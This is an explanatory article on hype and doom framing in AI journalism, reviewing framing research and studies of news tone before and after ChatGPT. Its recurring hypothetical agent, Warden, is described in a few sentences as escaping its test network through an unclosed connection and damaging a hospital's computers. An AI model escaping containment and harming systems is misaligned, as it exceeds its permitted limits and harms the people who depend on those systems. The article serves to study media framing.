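# Hype and doom framing in AI news and its effects on policy

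## What do hype and doom framing mean, and how could they affect policy?

News organizations have covered artificial intelligence (AI) heavily since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics often say they present AI either as a marvel (hype framing) or as a threat to humanity (doom framing), which leaves little room for how particular systems fail, who oversees them and what safeguards cost. Some critics also blame these framings for bad policy, drawing on about fifty years of research into how news affects public opinion and politics.

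Suppose a company releases Warden, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that finds and repairs flaws in other software. Reporters from two newspapers watch the same demonstration but stress different things. One newspaper runs the headline "Warden will end computer hacking for good, maker promises." The other runs "Warden could become the hacker nobody can stop, experts warn."

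They chose a frame, meaning the aspects of an issue that a text selects and stresses, which suggest what the problem is and what to do about it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy. The hopeful Warden headline presents hacking as the problem and implies that the remedy is to use Warden widely, while the fearful one presents Warden itself as the problem.

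Both headlines also have a valence frame, meaning they present something mainly as good (benefits) or bad (drawbacks or risks). *Between Risk and Opportunity* (Schuck and de Vreese, 2006) studied such frames in news about the European Union's 2004 enlargement, and *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) applied the idea to AI.

Hype and doom framing are narrower categories than positive and negative coverage. Hype framing stresses revolutionary benefits or powers of AI, while doom framing stresses catastrophe, loss of control or human extinction. Neither term implies that the claim is false. An article reporting that Warden saves a bank's security staff four hours a week is positive but not hype, and an article about lending software that turns down qualified Black applicants is negative but not doom. Counting negative articles therefore doesn't show how many use doom framing.

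Coverage is binary when it offers only the hopeful or the fearful view, without conditions, mechanisms or trade-offs. Concrete coverage names a system, how it failed or could fail, who is responsible, what safeguard applies and what that safeguard costs. One headline that comes close is "Warden left its test network through a connection its maker forgot to close; new human sign-off will double testing time". Leaving the test network is a failure mode, a specific way a system goes wrong. Concrete coverage can still be alarming, as this headline is.

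Some AI frames don't fit the contrast between hope and fear. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, sorted US debate from 2017 to 2019 into three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (bias, privacy, accountability) and competition (mainly with China). The competition frame combines promise with a threat from a rival country.

### Two definitions of hype

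The sociology of expectations studies how promises and forecasts about a technology change what people do in the present. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) call this the performative force of expectations. For example, investors who believe a forecast put money into the technology, which may help the forecast come true. Vicsek and colleagues take their definition of hype from this field. They require both exaggerated language, such as superlatives and talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and rising media attention. An exaggerated article published when attention isn't rising therefore contains hype framing but isn't part of a hype. The rise is relative, so a topic with only 50 articles a year can qualify if it had far fewer before. Vicsek and colleagues propose the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the topic also fills a substantial share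 of all news.

That definition usually covers only enthusiasm. A broader one includes dystopian claims as well as utopian ones, and some scholars now write of "doomsday hype," which combines very high expectations of AI's capabilities with an emphasis on catastrophe. Frank Smith, whose work Vicsek and colleagues cite for the broader definition, argued in the Cato Institute's *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* that hype has consequences whether or not it is accurate. For example, it can shape military research and draw attention away from less flashy but more significant change.

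In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became famous, Bareis (2026) defines hype as the emotional staging and circulation of an exaggerated and implausible promise, so calling something hype is already a criticism. Bareis accuses the people who spread hype of not caring whether their claims are true, but not of lying.

Two researchers using different definitions of hype could read the same hundred articles about human extinction, and one would report a wave of hype while the other reported none. Bareis's definition also requires researchers to judge plausibility before they can start counting, and that judgment is often disputed when the subject is AI.

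### Tone, accuracy and kinds of risk

A trained reader can code a story's tone from the text alone, without knowing anything about AI. Whether the story is accurate depends on facts outside the text, and sometimes on events that have not happened yet, so alarming and measured stories can both be right or wrong.

News coverage in the months before ChatGPT illustrates the second case. Vicsek and colleagues examined articles that three leading US newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, and found that reporters wrote more about AI's shortcomings than about grand promises. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and when it did, it tended to be criticized as unrealistic. Some writers told readers to expect small, gradual steps. The reporters may well have described the products of 2021 correctly, but their restraint was a poor guide to what came next, as ChatGPT was released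 five months after the period ended. Forecasts of disaster are even harder to judge, because a warning that something has a one-in-ten chance of happening is not refuted when it doesn't happen.

A finding that coverage is alarmist or calm is not enough to show whether it is misleading. Determining that requires comparing its claims with technical evidence, which few studies of news tone attempt.

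Much of the argument about doom framing concerns two kinds of danger. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms, which some studies call immediate risks, are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or job loss. A person can worry about both, and a legislature can act on both in one bill. A single event may also bear on both. If Warden leaves its test network and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers a present harm, and people who doubt that developers can control more capable agents gain evidence for their view.

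Many critics nonetheless suspect that attention to dramatic future dangers crowds out attention to present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Bareis borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for such future dangers, meaning "problems that it would be nice to have" compared with today's. Critics also complain that warnings can advertise the product. Both Warden headlines present the maker's account of the agent's power as fact, and critics call this kind of warning criti-hype.

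### Framing effects and agenda-setting

A framing effect occurs when the presentation of an issue changes how people judge it. The best-known demonstration, which Entman recounts, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so the expected number of survivors was also 200. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programs by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the certain option, although nothing but the wording had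 changed.

News stories rarely differ only in wording. In the Warden headlines, each reporter included information that the other left out. If readers of the two articles end up with different opinions, the cause could be the emphasis or the facts.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. The effects on opinion were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. This is a problem for critics of AI news, because if the press as a whole offers both hype and doom, many readers will see both, and the frames may partly cancel each other out.

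Agenda-setting is the process by which attention to an issue in one place, such as the news, raises its priority in another, such as a legislature. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers learn how important an issue is from the amount of news about it and where that news appears. On this view, news may influence which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions. The boundary between agenda-setting and framing has since blurred. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, such as whether an article about AI dwells on jobs or on weapons.

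Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is similar to what critics say about AI. US news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. Journalists gave both sides space, so they could regard their coverage as balanced. Negotiation was outside the frame and was not considered newsworthy, so it won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

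### The causal chain that critics assume

In June 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a warning from AI ethicists and researchers that business hype was "distorting policy makers' views of the power and fallibility of such technology." Vicsek and colleagues quote the article. The warning is plausible, but the full case against hype and doom framing needs five separate claims:

1. News coverage of AI is binary.
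2. Binary coverage changes what readers believe.
3. It displaces discussion of specific failures, oversight and costs.
4. Legislators respond to the coverage, or to the public concern it raises.
5. The laws they write are worse for it.

The whole chain of claims can be unlikely even when there is good evidence for each one. If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence.

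Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people or software, can test whether coverage is binary. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, three graduate students coded 208 articles on 40 variables. The team checked the coders' agreement on a subset using Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scores generally exceeded 0.80. High agreement does not make a sample representative, and the three newspapers differed considerably in how positive they were. Entman warns that simple tallies give a passing remark in the last paragraph as much weight as the headline.

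Counting articles can't show what readers took from them, because readers bring their own beliefs. Schuck and de Vreese therefore paired their content analysis with a framing experiment, which randomly assigns people to read differently framed texts and then compares their answers to questions. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. However, participants read what the researcher gives them, often only once and without a competing article, so an effect found in the experiment may be smaller or absent outside it.

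Changing a reader's beliefs also doesn't necessarily displace other concerns. Someone who finishes the fearful Warden article more worried about runaway AI may be just as interested in biased lending software as before, or more so. An experiment can test this by asking readers about both. Researchers can also track concrete news coverage over time, but they need to look at the number of concrete articles as well as their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 10 of them concrete, and 400 the next year, 20 of them concrete. The concrete share has halved from 10 to 5 percent, but the number of concrete articles has doubled. Whether that counts as displacement depends on whether readers are short of attention or information.

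The usual evidence on whether news coverage influences legislators comes from time series. Researchers measure attention to AI in the news and in the legislature each week or month, then test whether past news attention helps predict legislative attention better than the legislature's own past attention does alone. Schiff, who applied such methods to the public, the press and Congress, cautions that they can only hint at causation. For example, a product launch might draw reporters' attention first and legislators' attention a week later, without either group influencing the other.

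Politicians can also influence news coverage. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The contingency of the mass media's political agenda setting power*, cite work on three US safety laws in which the *New York Times* followed the Senate's legislative process instead of leading it. Other studies find that news affects what politicians pay attention to, and *One concept, many interpretations* reports an attempt to explain the contradictory findings by differences in research design, including the issue, country and period studied. Legislators also read newspapers, so coverage might affect them directly, without changing public opinion. Small framing effects on ordinary readers would then weaken the critics' case but not refute it.

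Frightening headlines can prompt legislators to give speeches without leading them to draft or pass bills. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) reports that most studies with relatively strong media effects looked at parliamentary debates or politicians' public statements, and that fewer found such effects on policy measures with tangible consequences.

To test the last claim, researchers can read the laws and check whether their provisions match what the news stressed while legislators were drafting them. They can also look in drafts and hearing records for signs that the provisions came from the news rather than from lobbying or another country's law. They also need a standard for "worse." One candidate, which follows from the definition of concrete coverage, is whether the law specifies which systems it covers, what failures it addresses, who must act and at what cost. But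 a law could meet that standard and still be bad, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which laws are bad.

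## How positive or fearful is AI news coverage?

Most studies find that favorable articles about AI outnumber unfavorable ones. The study with the most detail on hype and doom found little of either, but it covers the year before ChatGPT's release. Warnings became more common after the release, and in a count for the third quarter of 2026, fear was more common than excitement. The share of negative articles was 6 percent in one study, 21 percent in another and 37 percent in a third. Much of that variation comes from which articles the researchers chose and how they interpreted them.

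### How researchers measure tone

To build a sample for a content analysis, researchers usually search a news database for a phrase such as "artificial intelligence", limit the search to certain outlets and dates, and discard articles that mention AI only in passing. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) searched for 2025 articles that linked AI to Danish companies and found 1,203. They removed 14 that were behind a paywall, 83 duplicates and 608 with no real connection between AI and a Danish company, which left 498.

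Researchers next write a codebook, the rules coders use to classify articles. The Danish team, three journalists on a fellowship, called an article positive if its headline and subheading mainly presented AI as an opportunity, a solution or a source of growth, and negative if they mainly presented it as a problem, risk or threat. Vicsek and colleagues instead recorded benefits and costs, counting those the article treated as certain or possible but not those it called unlikely. Under that rule, a lawsuit over a biased hiring program and a guess about the harm such programs might do in 2050 both count as costs.

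Coders then check whether they apply the rules the same way. In their first trial, the three Danish journalists each rated the same ten articles on a five-point scale, and all three agreed on the tone of only 25 percent of them. They agreed more often after cutting the scale to three points, but they tested it on the same ten articles after discussing their disagreements, so the improvement is weak evidence that the rules had become clear.

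Simple agreement rates also flatter coders, who sometimes agree by luck. Two people who guessed at random among three equally likely categories would agree a third of the time. Like Krippendorff's alpha, a measure called Brennan and Prediger's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here P is the share of items on which coders agree and q is the number of categories. If coders agree on 75 percent of items and have three categories, kappa is (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.63. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) reported a kappa of 0.70 for its coders' choice of frame.

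That team needed eleven trained coders for 1,588 articles, so researchers with larger samples use software. A sentiment model learns from examples that people have labeled, then labels each text positive, neutral or negative. A topic model groups texts by the words that tend to appear together, and researchers then name the groups. For example, Zai and colleagues' software found a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom" and "nvidia", and they named it "economic optimism".

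Software that rates the tone of news applies the same rule to every article but can miss the meaning of a sentence. The headline "Warden stops attack on hospital" is favorable to Warden, but a program that relies on the tone of individual words may rate it as negative because it contains "attack".

### Three US newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues drew their 208 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They included only articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. In the remaining 17 percent, either neither dominated or neither appeared.

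The criticism that AI coverage is binary depends more on how many articles leave out one side. Some 18 percent mentioned only benefits and 15 percent only costs, so about a third were one-sided. About half mentioned both but gave them unequal weight, with 27 percent stressing benefits and 22 percent stressing costs.

These figures only roughly test the critics' charge that coverage is binary. A short article about software that reads X-rays can mention only benefits without exaggerating them. An article that mentions both benefits and risks can still be binary if it pairs a promise of paradise with a prediction of ruin and explains neither.

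The balance differed greatly between newspapers, and even more according to whom the reporter quoted:

| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quote only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quote invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
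| Quote no invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample, so the interests of its business readers strongly affect the overall result. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead in about 42 percent of articles and costs in about 40 percent, narrowing the gap from nine points to less than two.

"Invested" here covers anyone working on the AI product under discussion, including university researchers. The gap between 71 and 12 percent is the largest in the study, but it doesn't show that quoting developers makes reporters more favorable. Articles about product launches tend to be favorable and to quote the product's maker, while articles about scandals may do neither. The 41 articles that quoted no invested people include some that quoted nobody.

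A fifth of the articles that quoted only invested people still stressed costs, because the reporters added their own criticism. The share was 38 percent at the *Times* and 7 percent at the *Journal*. Among articles that quoted politicians or officials, 63 percent stressed costs, as did seven of the eight articles that quoted activists.

Cost framing also covers much more than fear. The most common cost, cited in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. A reporter who calls today's systems "clunky and erratic" is criticizing AI for being weak, whereas doom framing depends on AI being powerful. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent of the articles, bias and inequality in 25 percent, and surveillance or privacy in 20 percent. Only 9 percent raised unforeseen or runaway risks. Five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only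 a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

The reported benefits were mostly modest too. In 57 percent of the articles, reporters described some AI application as fast, capable or working well. Economic benefits appeared in 29 percent, improvements to people's lives in 25 percent and medical benefits in 16 percent.

Vicsek and colleagues coded extreme language separately, looking for hype rhetoric, which expresses very positive or grandiose expectations, and disappointment rhetoric, which describes AI as falling short of earlier expectations. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype rhetoric usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment sometimes filled a whole article, such as a *Times* piece that called IBM's Watson system "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological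 hype". Some reporters welcomed slow progress because it would preserve jobs.

A newspaper's average tone did not reliably show how often it published extreme claims. The *Post* was the most critical of the three newspapers, but it published the most articles with hype rhetoric and the most statements about extreme harm, including a columnist's suggestion that humans might have "spawned something we cannot govern." Such warnings were still a very small part of its coverage.

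Reporters were optimistic mainly when they wrote about the future. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and those that covered only the present stressed costs more often than benefits (48 to 39 percent). But 41 percent of all articles also compared the present with the future, and the great majority of these described a future that was better in at least some respects. Articles that quoted only people with a stake were almost four times as likely to describe a better future as articles that quoted only people without one.

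This was also a quiet year for AI coverage. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues describe the mood of 2021–22 as disillusionment, meaning that expectations were no longer extravagant but were still more positive than negative. Their results show that leading newspapers could cover AI for a year with little hype or doom, but can't show whether this continued after ChatGPT made AI a daily subject. The researchers think later coverage probably gave existential risk more attention.

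Other research on AI coverage from before ChatGPT also finds that it leaned positive. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from a German research institute, says earlier studies found the coverage generally optimistic and focused on benefits. Zai and colleagues studied a broadsheet and a tabloid from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland) over two years that ended thirteen days before ChatGPT's release. Their coders most often found a progress frame, which presents AI as a practical help or a concrete danger in everyday life. It made up 35.5 percent of all frames, and the favorable version was more common.

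### What changed after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They excluded subscription sites, so none of the three newspapers in the earlier US study appears. The number of articles rose about sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although they report a tenfold increase in the abstract.

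Their software labeled the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the kind of situation that a word evokes, together with the roles people and things play in it. For example, "warn" in "Experts warn that Warden could escape" evokes a warning, with the experts as speakers. A semantic frame is narrower than a news frame, which concerns a whole text.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of that increase may be due to articles mentioning AI more often, an average of 11.8 times after the release compared with 8.8 before it, which gave such frames more chances to appear. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all semantic frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and longer discussions of AI can't account for that. Warnings grew fastest, to about three times their earlier share.

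A sentence about danger may present AI as a protection, as when a bank uses it to catch fraud. Two annotators therefore read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. They agreed on more than 75 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of at least 0.63. These percentages describe only sentences about danger, not AI coverage as a whole.

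Specific misuse, such as fraud and abuse, accounted for much of the increase. The share of danger-related sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. This category is the closest match to doom framing, but it includes vague remarks that AI is risky, which fall well short of predicting catastrophe. Ryazanov and colleagues call the new tone more alarmist, but their counts don't measure whether the warnings were exaggerated.

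The volume of AI coverage on these sites changed far more than its tone. Multiplying the monthly totals by the share of articles with danger-related language gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 after it. Articles without such language rose from about 82 a month to about 465.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) appears to show the opposite. It analyzes 24,827 English-language articles about generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other content), published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. A sentiment model labeled 66 percent of the articles neutral and 28 percent positive, leaving 6 percent negative.

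One reason is that about 12 percent of the sample, 3,076 items, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Another may be that the software was trained to recognize sentiment in tweets, and it labeled about 74 percent of test tweets correctly. News prose is usually calmer than a tweet, so the software may have labeled some critical articles neutral.

The two studies could also both be right, because they measure different things. If an article has twenty sentences about a new chatbot and one about an expert's warning, Ryazanov and colleagues' method will register the danger, but a sentiment model may well label the whole article neutral or positive.

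Xian and colleagues also averaged sentiment by week, counting a positive article as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. These averages can hide the split between positive and negative articles that critics of binary coverage are looking for. The overall shares give an average of 0.28 − 0.06, or 0.22. Coverage that was 61 percent positive and 39 percent negative, with no neutral articles, would have the same average.

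Studies that run past 2023 don't show coverage becoming steadily more fearful. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, which drew on data on 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's release, describes a general trend toward cautious optimism. In Denmark, Vestergaard and colleagues rated 47 percent of the 2025 business articles positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative.

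Tone in the Danish study varied by type of outlet. In trade publications, 54 percent of articles were positive and 11 percent were negative, while local media had no negative articles. Coverage in national news media was almost evenly divided, with 38 percent of articles positive, 28 percent neutral and 34 percent negative. The study covers only articles about companies, so it probably leaves out much of the coverage in which fear would be strongest, such as articles about war or elections.

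Some of the negative Danish articles may even favor AI. Of the 27 articles about companies that made little or no use of AI, the journalists rated 78 percent as negative. Those 21 or so articles make up about a fifth of all the negative ones. One of the headlines, "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI", implies that the companies ought to catch up.

Evidence on 2026 is thin. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), written for public relations professionals, describes a review of 3,481 articles by the media-monitoring company CARMA. The review found that in the third quarter of 2026, fear passed excitement for the first time, by 38 to 32 percent. The 38 percent is not comparable to the 37 percent of US newspaper articles that stressed costs in 2021–22, because many of those articles complained that AI was disappointing, not that it was frightening. If the new figures hold up, fear's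 six-point lead is a real change from earlier studies, but excitement is still common in the coverage.

### Countries and topics

North American AI news appears gloomier than AI news elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI (2026)*, which compares the lessons in AI stories across regions, finds that North American stories put unusual emphasis on caution, while stories elsewhere balance caution with innovation and collaboration. The difference shrinks substantially after controlling for how negative the stories are, which suggests that North American stories are more cautionary largely because they are more negative. Concern is greatest in stories about politics, but it is also high in stories about law, media and entertainment.

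That finding contrasts with US newspaper coverage in 2021–22, which emphasized benefits. North American coverage may have become more negative since then, as data from before and after ChatGPT's release suggest. The choice of outlets may also matter, since the *Journal* and the *Post* differed widely within a single year.

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compares newspapers in the UK, the US, China and India. According to a summary of the paper, British and American newspapers concentrate on risks such as job loss, unlike Chinese and Indian ones. The study classified the coverage using a list of hopes and fears from the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. The list pairs, for example, the hope that machines will free people from work with the fear that they will make people obsolete.

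This study also comes closest to supporting the charge that coverage is binary. In all four countries, stories in which technology by itself brings salvation or ruin were more common than nuanced accounts, according to another summary of *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*. The method may have contributed to that result, because coders working from a list of utopian and dystopian themes are more likely to notice those themes than an article about who audits a hospital's software. Vicsek and colleagues' coders recorded everyday benefits and drawbacks, and these made up most of what they found.

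Countries' tone scores can also differ because their reporters choose different topics, even if they treat each topic the same way. Xian and colleagues found that 35 percent of Canadian articles on generative AI and 31 percent of British ones were about regulation and security, while 38 percent of Indian ones were about companies' new technology. Articles on regulation and security were neutral to negative in tone, and those on corporate technology were more positive.

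Tone also varies by topic within a country. In Denmark, 72 percent of articles on efficiency, savings and financial results were positive, while articles on regulation leaned negative. A rise in negative coverage might therefore mean that reporters have become more hostile to AI, or that governments have begun to regulate it and reporters are covering the debate.

### How much depends on the method

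Zai and colleagues tested the effect of the method directly by having both people and software classify coverage from the same newspapers. The software sorted the articles into 100 topics with a sentiment attached, and two researchers matched each topic to a frame using its 15 most characteristic words.

Human coders and software largely agreed on what the articles were about. The progress frame was the most common in both the human coding (35.5 percent) and the automated coding (29.6 percent). But they disagreed about whether the articles were for or against AI. Human coders found more favorable than unfavorable versions of the progress frame, while the software found the opposite. They disagreed in the same way about articles on economic consequences. The software also found about half as much discussion of AI's limits and uncertainties as the human coders did (8.3 percent versus 16 percent).

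Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's inability to take context into account. It classifies articles by combinations of words, not by what the writer is claiming, so it may classify an article about a program that finds tumors early as negative because the article contains many words about disease. The software also overcounted politicians, who made up a third of the speakers it identified but 3 percent in the human coding, partly because it included politicians whom an article named but didn't quote. The comparison isn't exact, since the human coders counted each frame they saw while the software estimated how likely each frame was to be present. Even so, the difference in method was enough to change the overall result from mostly favorable coverage to mostly unfavorable.

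Researchers can't correct every automated result by the same amount, because Zai and colleagues' software made the news look worse than people judged it to be, while Xian and colleagues' software found hardly any negative articles. Automated results are more trustworthy when they track change over time, because a program that misreads the same share of articles every month will still detect a rise. The increase in warnings after ChatGPT's release is stronger evidence because it is a change over time and human annotators confirmed it.

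Studies that use only headlines have a different problem, since they may overstate how one-sided articles are. The Danish journalists chose headlines and subheadings because these usually set an article's angle. Vicsek and colleagues note that most other researchers also analyzed only headlines or parts of articles, because so many articles were published after ChatGPT's release. A headline has room for one point, and qualifications tend to come further down. For example, a reporter whose headline calls Warden "the hacker nobody can stop" may explain in the tenth paragraph that engineers stopped it in four minutes. Headline studies do describe quite well what people see when they read no further.

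Whether coverage counts as hype also depends on the definition, even when researchers agree about what the articles contain. Vicsek and colleagues require that attention be rising. AI coverage in 2021–22 was lower than in 2019 but much higher than in the early 2010s, so whether it meets that requirement depends on the starting year.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and rejected the idea that journalists simply hype AI. According to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester news release about their work, they found fascination with ChatGPT alongside tension and uncertainty about AI's future. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Those comparisons could be evidence of hype if the term includes dystopian exaggeration.

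Magalhães and Smit argue that the three newspapers shared a different assumption, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". Reporters treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its direction as uncertain. Magalhães says this served the interests of large technology companies and left too little room for people who want to resist the technology. Studies that sort articles into positive, neutral and negative would miss this pattern. For example, "AI will transform every job, for better or worse" is balanced in tone, but a reporter who writes it accepts the industry's forecast without asking whether it is true.

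## Why do journalists report extreme promises and extreme warnings?

Reporters get much of their AI news from AI companies, which helps explain the extreme promises. Extreme warnings are harder to explain, because companies don't usually tell the public that their products may kill everyone. Some critics argue that AI companies profit from the fear, and others blame a network of advocates. The evidence favors a simpler explanation for where the warnings come from, which is that many AI researchers are worried and reporters say so. That doesn't explain why some warnings get far more attention than others.

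### Company sources

A product launch gives a reporter something new to write about and an executive to interview. A hospital's routine check of its diagnostic software usually offers neither, though readers may learn more from it about how AI works in practice.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research on journalists' dependence on industry, most of it from before the generative AI boom. In a 2018 study of British news led by J. Scott Brennen, nearly 60 percent of AI articles centered on industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up 33 percent of the sources, almost twice the academic share. The same team wrote that coverage led readers to expect technologies that could solve nearly any problem. Researchers in Canada found that journalists treated AI more as business news than as science news, and that established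 outlets quoted very few critics.

A reporter's beat may also matter. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) says that business and technology journalists have followed the hype, while many others who should have been paying attention have not. The column criticises both hype and "incurious scepticism".

Even careful reporters may have no source of facts about an unreleased model except its maker, because outsiders can rarely test it. The study of three US newspapers found that articles quoting only people invested in a product tend to be favorable. But AI companies employ many of the people who know most about the dangers of AI, so relying on companies can also bring warnings into the news.

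### The pull of negative headlines

Another common explanation is that frightening stories attract audiences. Nielsen cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blames the old newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads" for what she calls the "AI panic". Nancy Jecker, quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, suggests that outlets looking for clicks are tempted to emphasize distant disasters.

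Large experiments on headlines offer some evidence that negative wording attracts readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 22,743 randomized trials from Upworthy, a website known for viral stories. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. The trials covered about 105,000 versions and produced about 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, so a headline that would otherwise get 1,500 clicks would get about 35 more. That is a small gain for one article, but editors who test headlines every day could learn to favor negative words.

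Clicks are only one measure of what audiences want. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) compared news posts on social media in six countries. Negative posts drew fewer reactions than other posts, and negative political posts also drew fewer comments. Negativity usually had no effect on sharing, and otherwise reduced it. These results can be consistent with negative headlines getting more clicks, because people may click on a grim headline without wanting to "like" it. This study also compared posts about different events, so the events may explain part of the difference. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which also draws on headline experiments, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether positive or negative emotion appeals more.

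None of these studies is about AI. Favorable AI articles have long outnumbered unfavorable ones, so negativity can't be what determines which stories editors publish. The desire for clicks is more likely to affect how an editor words a headline about a warning than how positive the coverage is overall.

### Probabilities of extinction

People who discuss AI risk often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, put his at 10 to 20 percent. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

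A numerical estimate of AI risk is useful to a reporter because it fits in a headline and can be set beside someone else's estimate. But Hinton and Hubinger estimated different risks, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone and only Hubinger set a ten-year limit. Neither could calculate the chance from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Stanciuc (2026) told readers in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate.

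*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". A reporter could ask what events an estimate assumes, or what would lower it. The answers would make the coverage more concrete and show when someone has no clear reasoning behind the number.

Claims can lose their qualifications even when they contain no number. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. MacInnes observes in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that many news reports contained some version of the sentence "Artificial intelligence could kill off humanity within the decade." Coxon shares the fear, so the shorter sentence doesn't misrepresent him much, but it leaves out whose belief it is, which readers need to know to judge the claim.

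### Words that give software a mind

Ordinary grammar can also make AI sound more capable than it is. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" is agentic, meaning it presents the program as doing something. "ChatGPT thinks the essay is good" is mentalistic, because it also presents the program as having a mind. Many critics say such wording spreads companies' claims about how humanlike their products are.

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) tested how common this is. They collected 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They used software to pick out 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then to find 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. They classified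 these sentences by hand.

The study found agentic wording in 45.5 percent of the articles about language models. Only 8.8 percent of them used mentalistic wording, which describes a model as having a mind. That was about 144 articles, or 0.8 percent of the whole collection. No article described a model as having feelings. Mentalistic wording was more common than expected in the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, but its frequency didn't differ significantly between regions, so a newsroom's habits probably matter more than its country.

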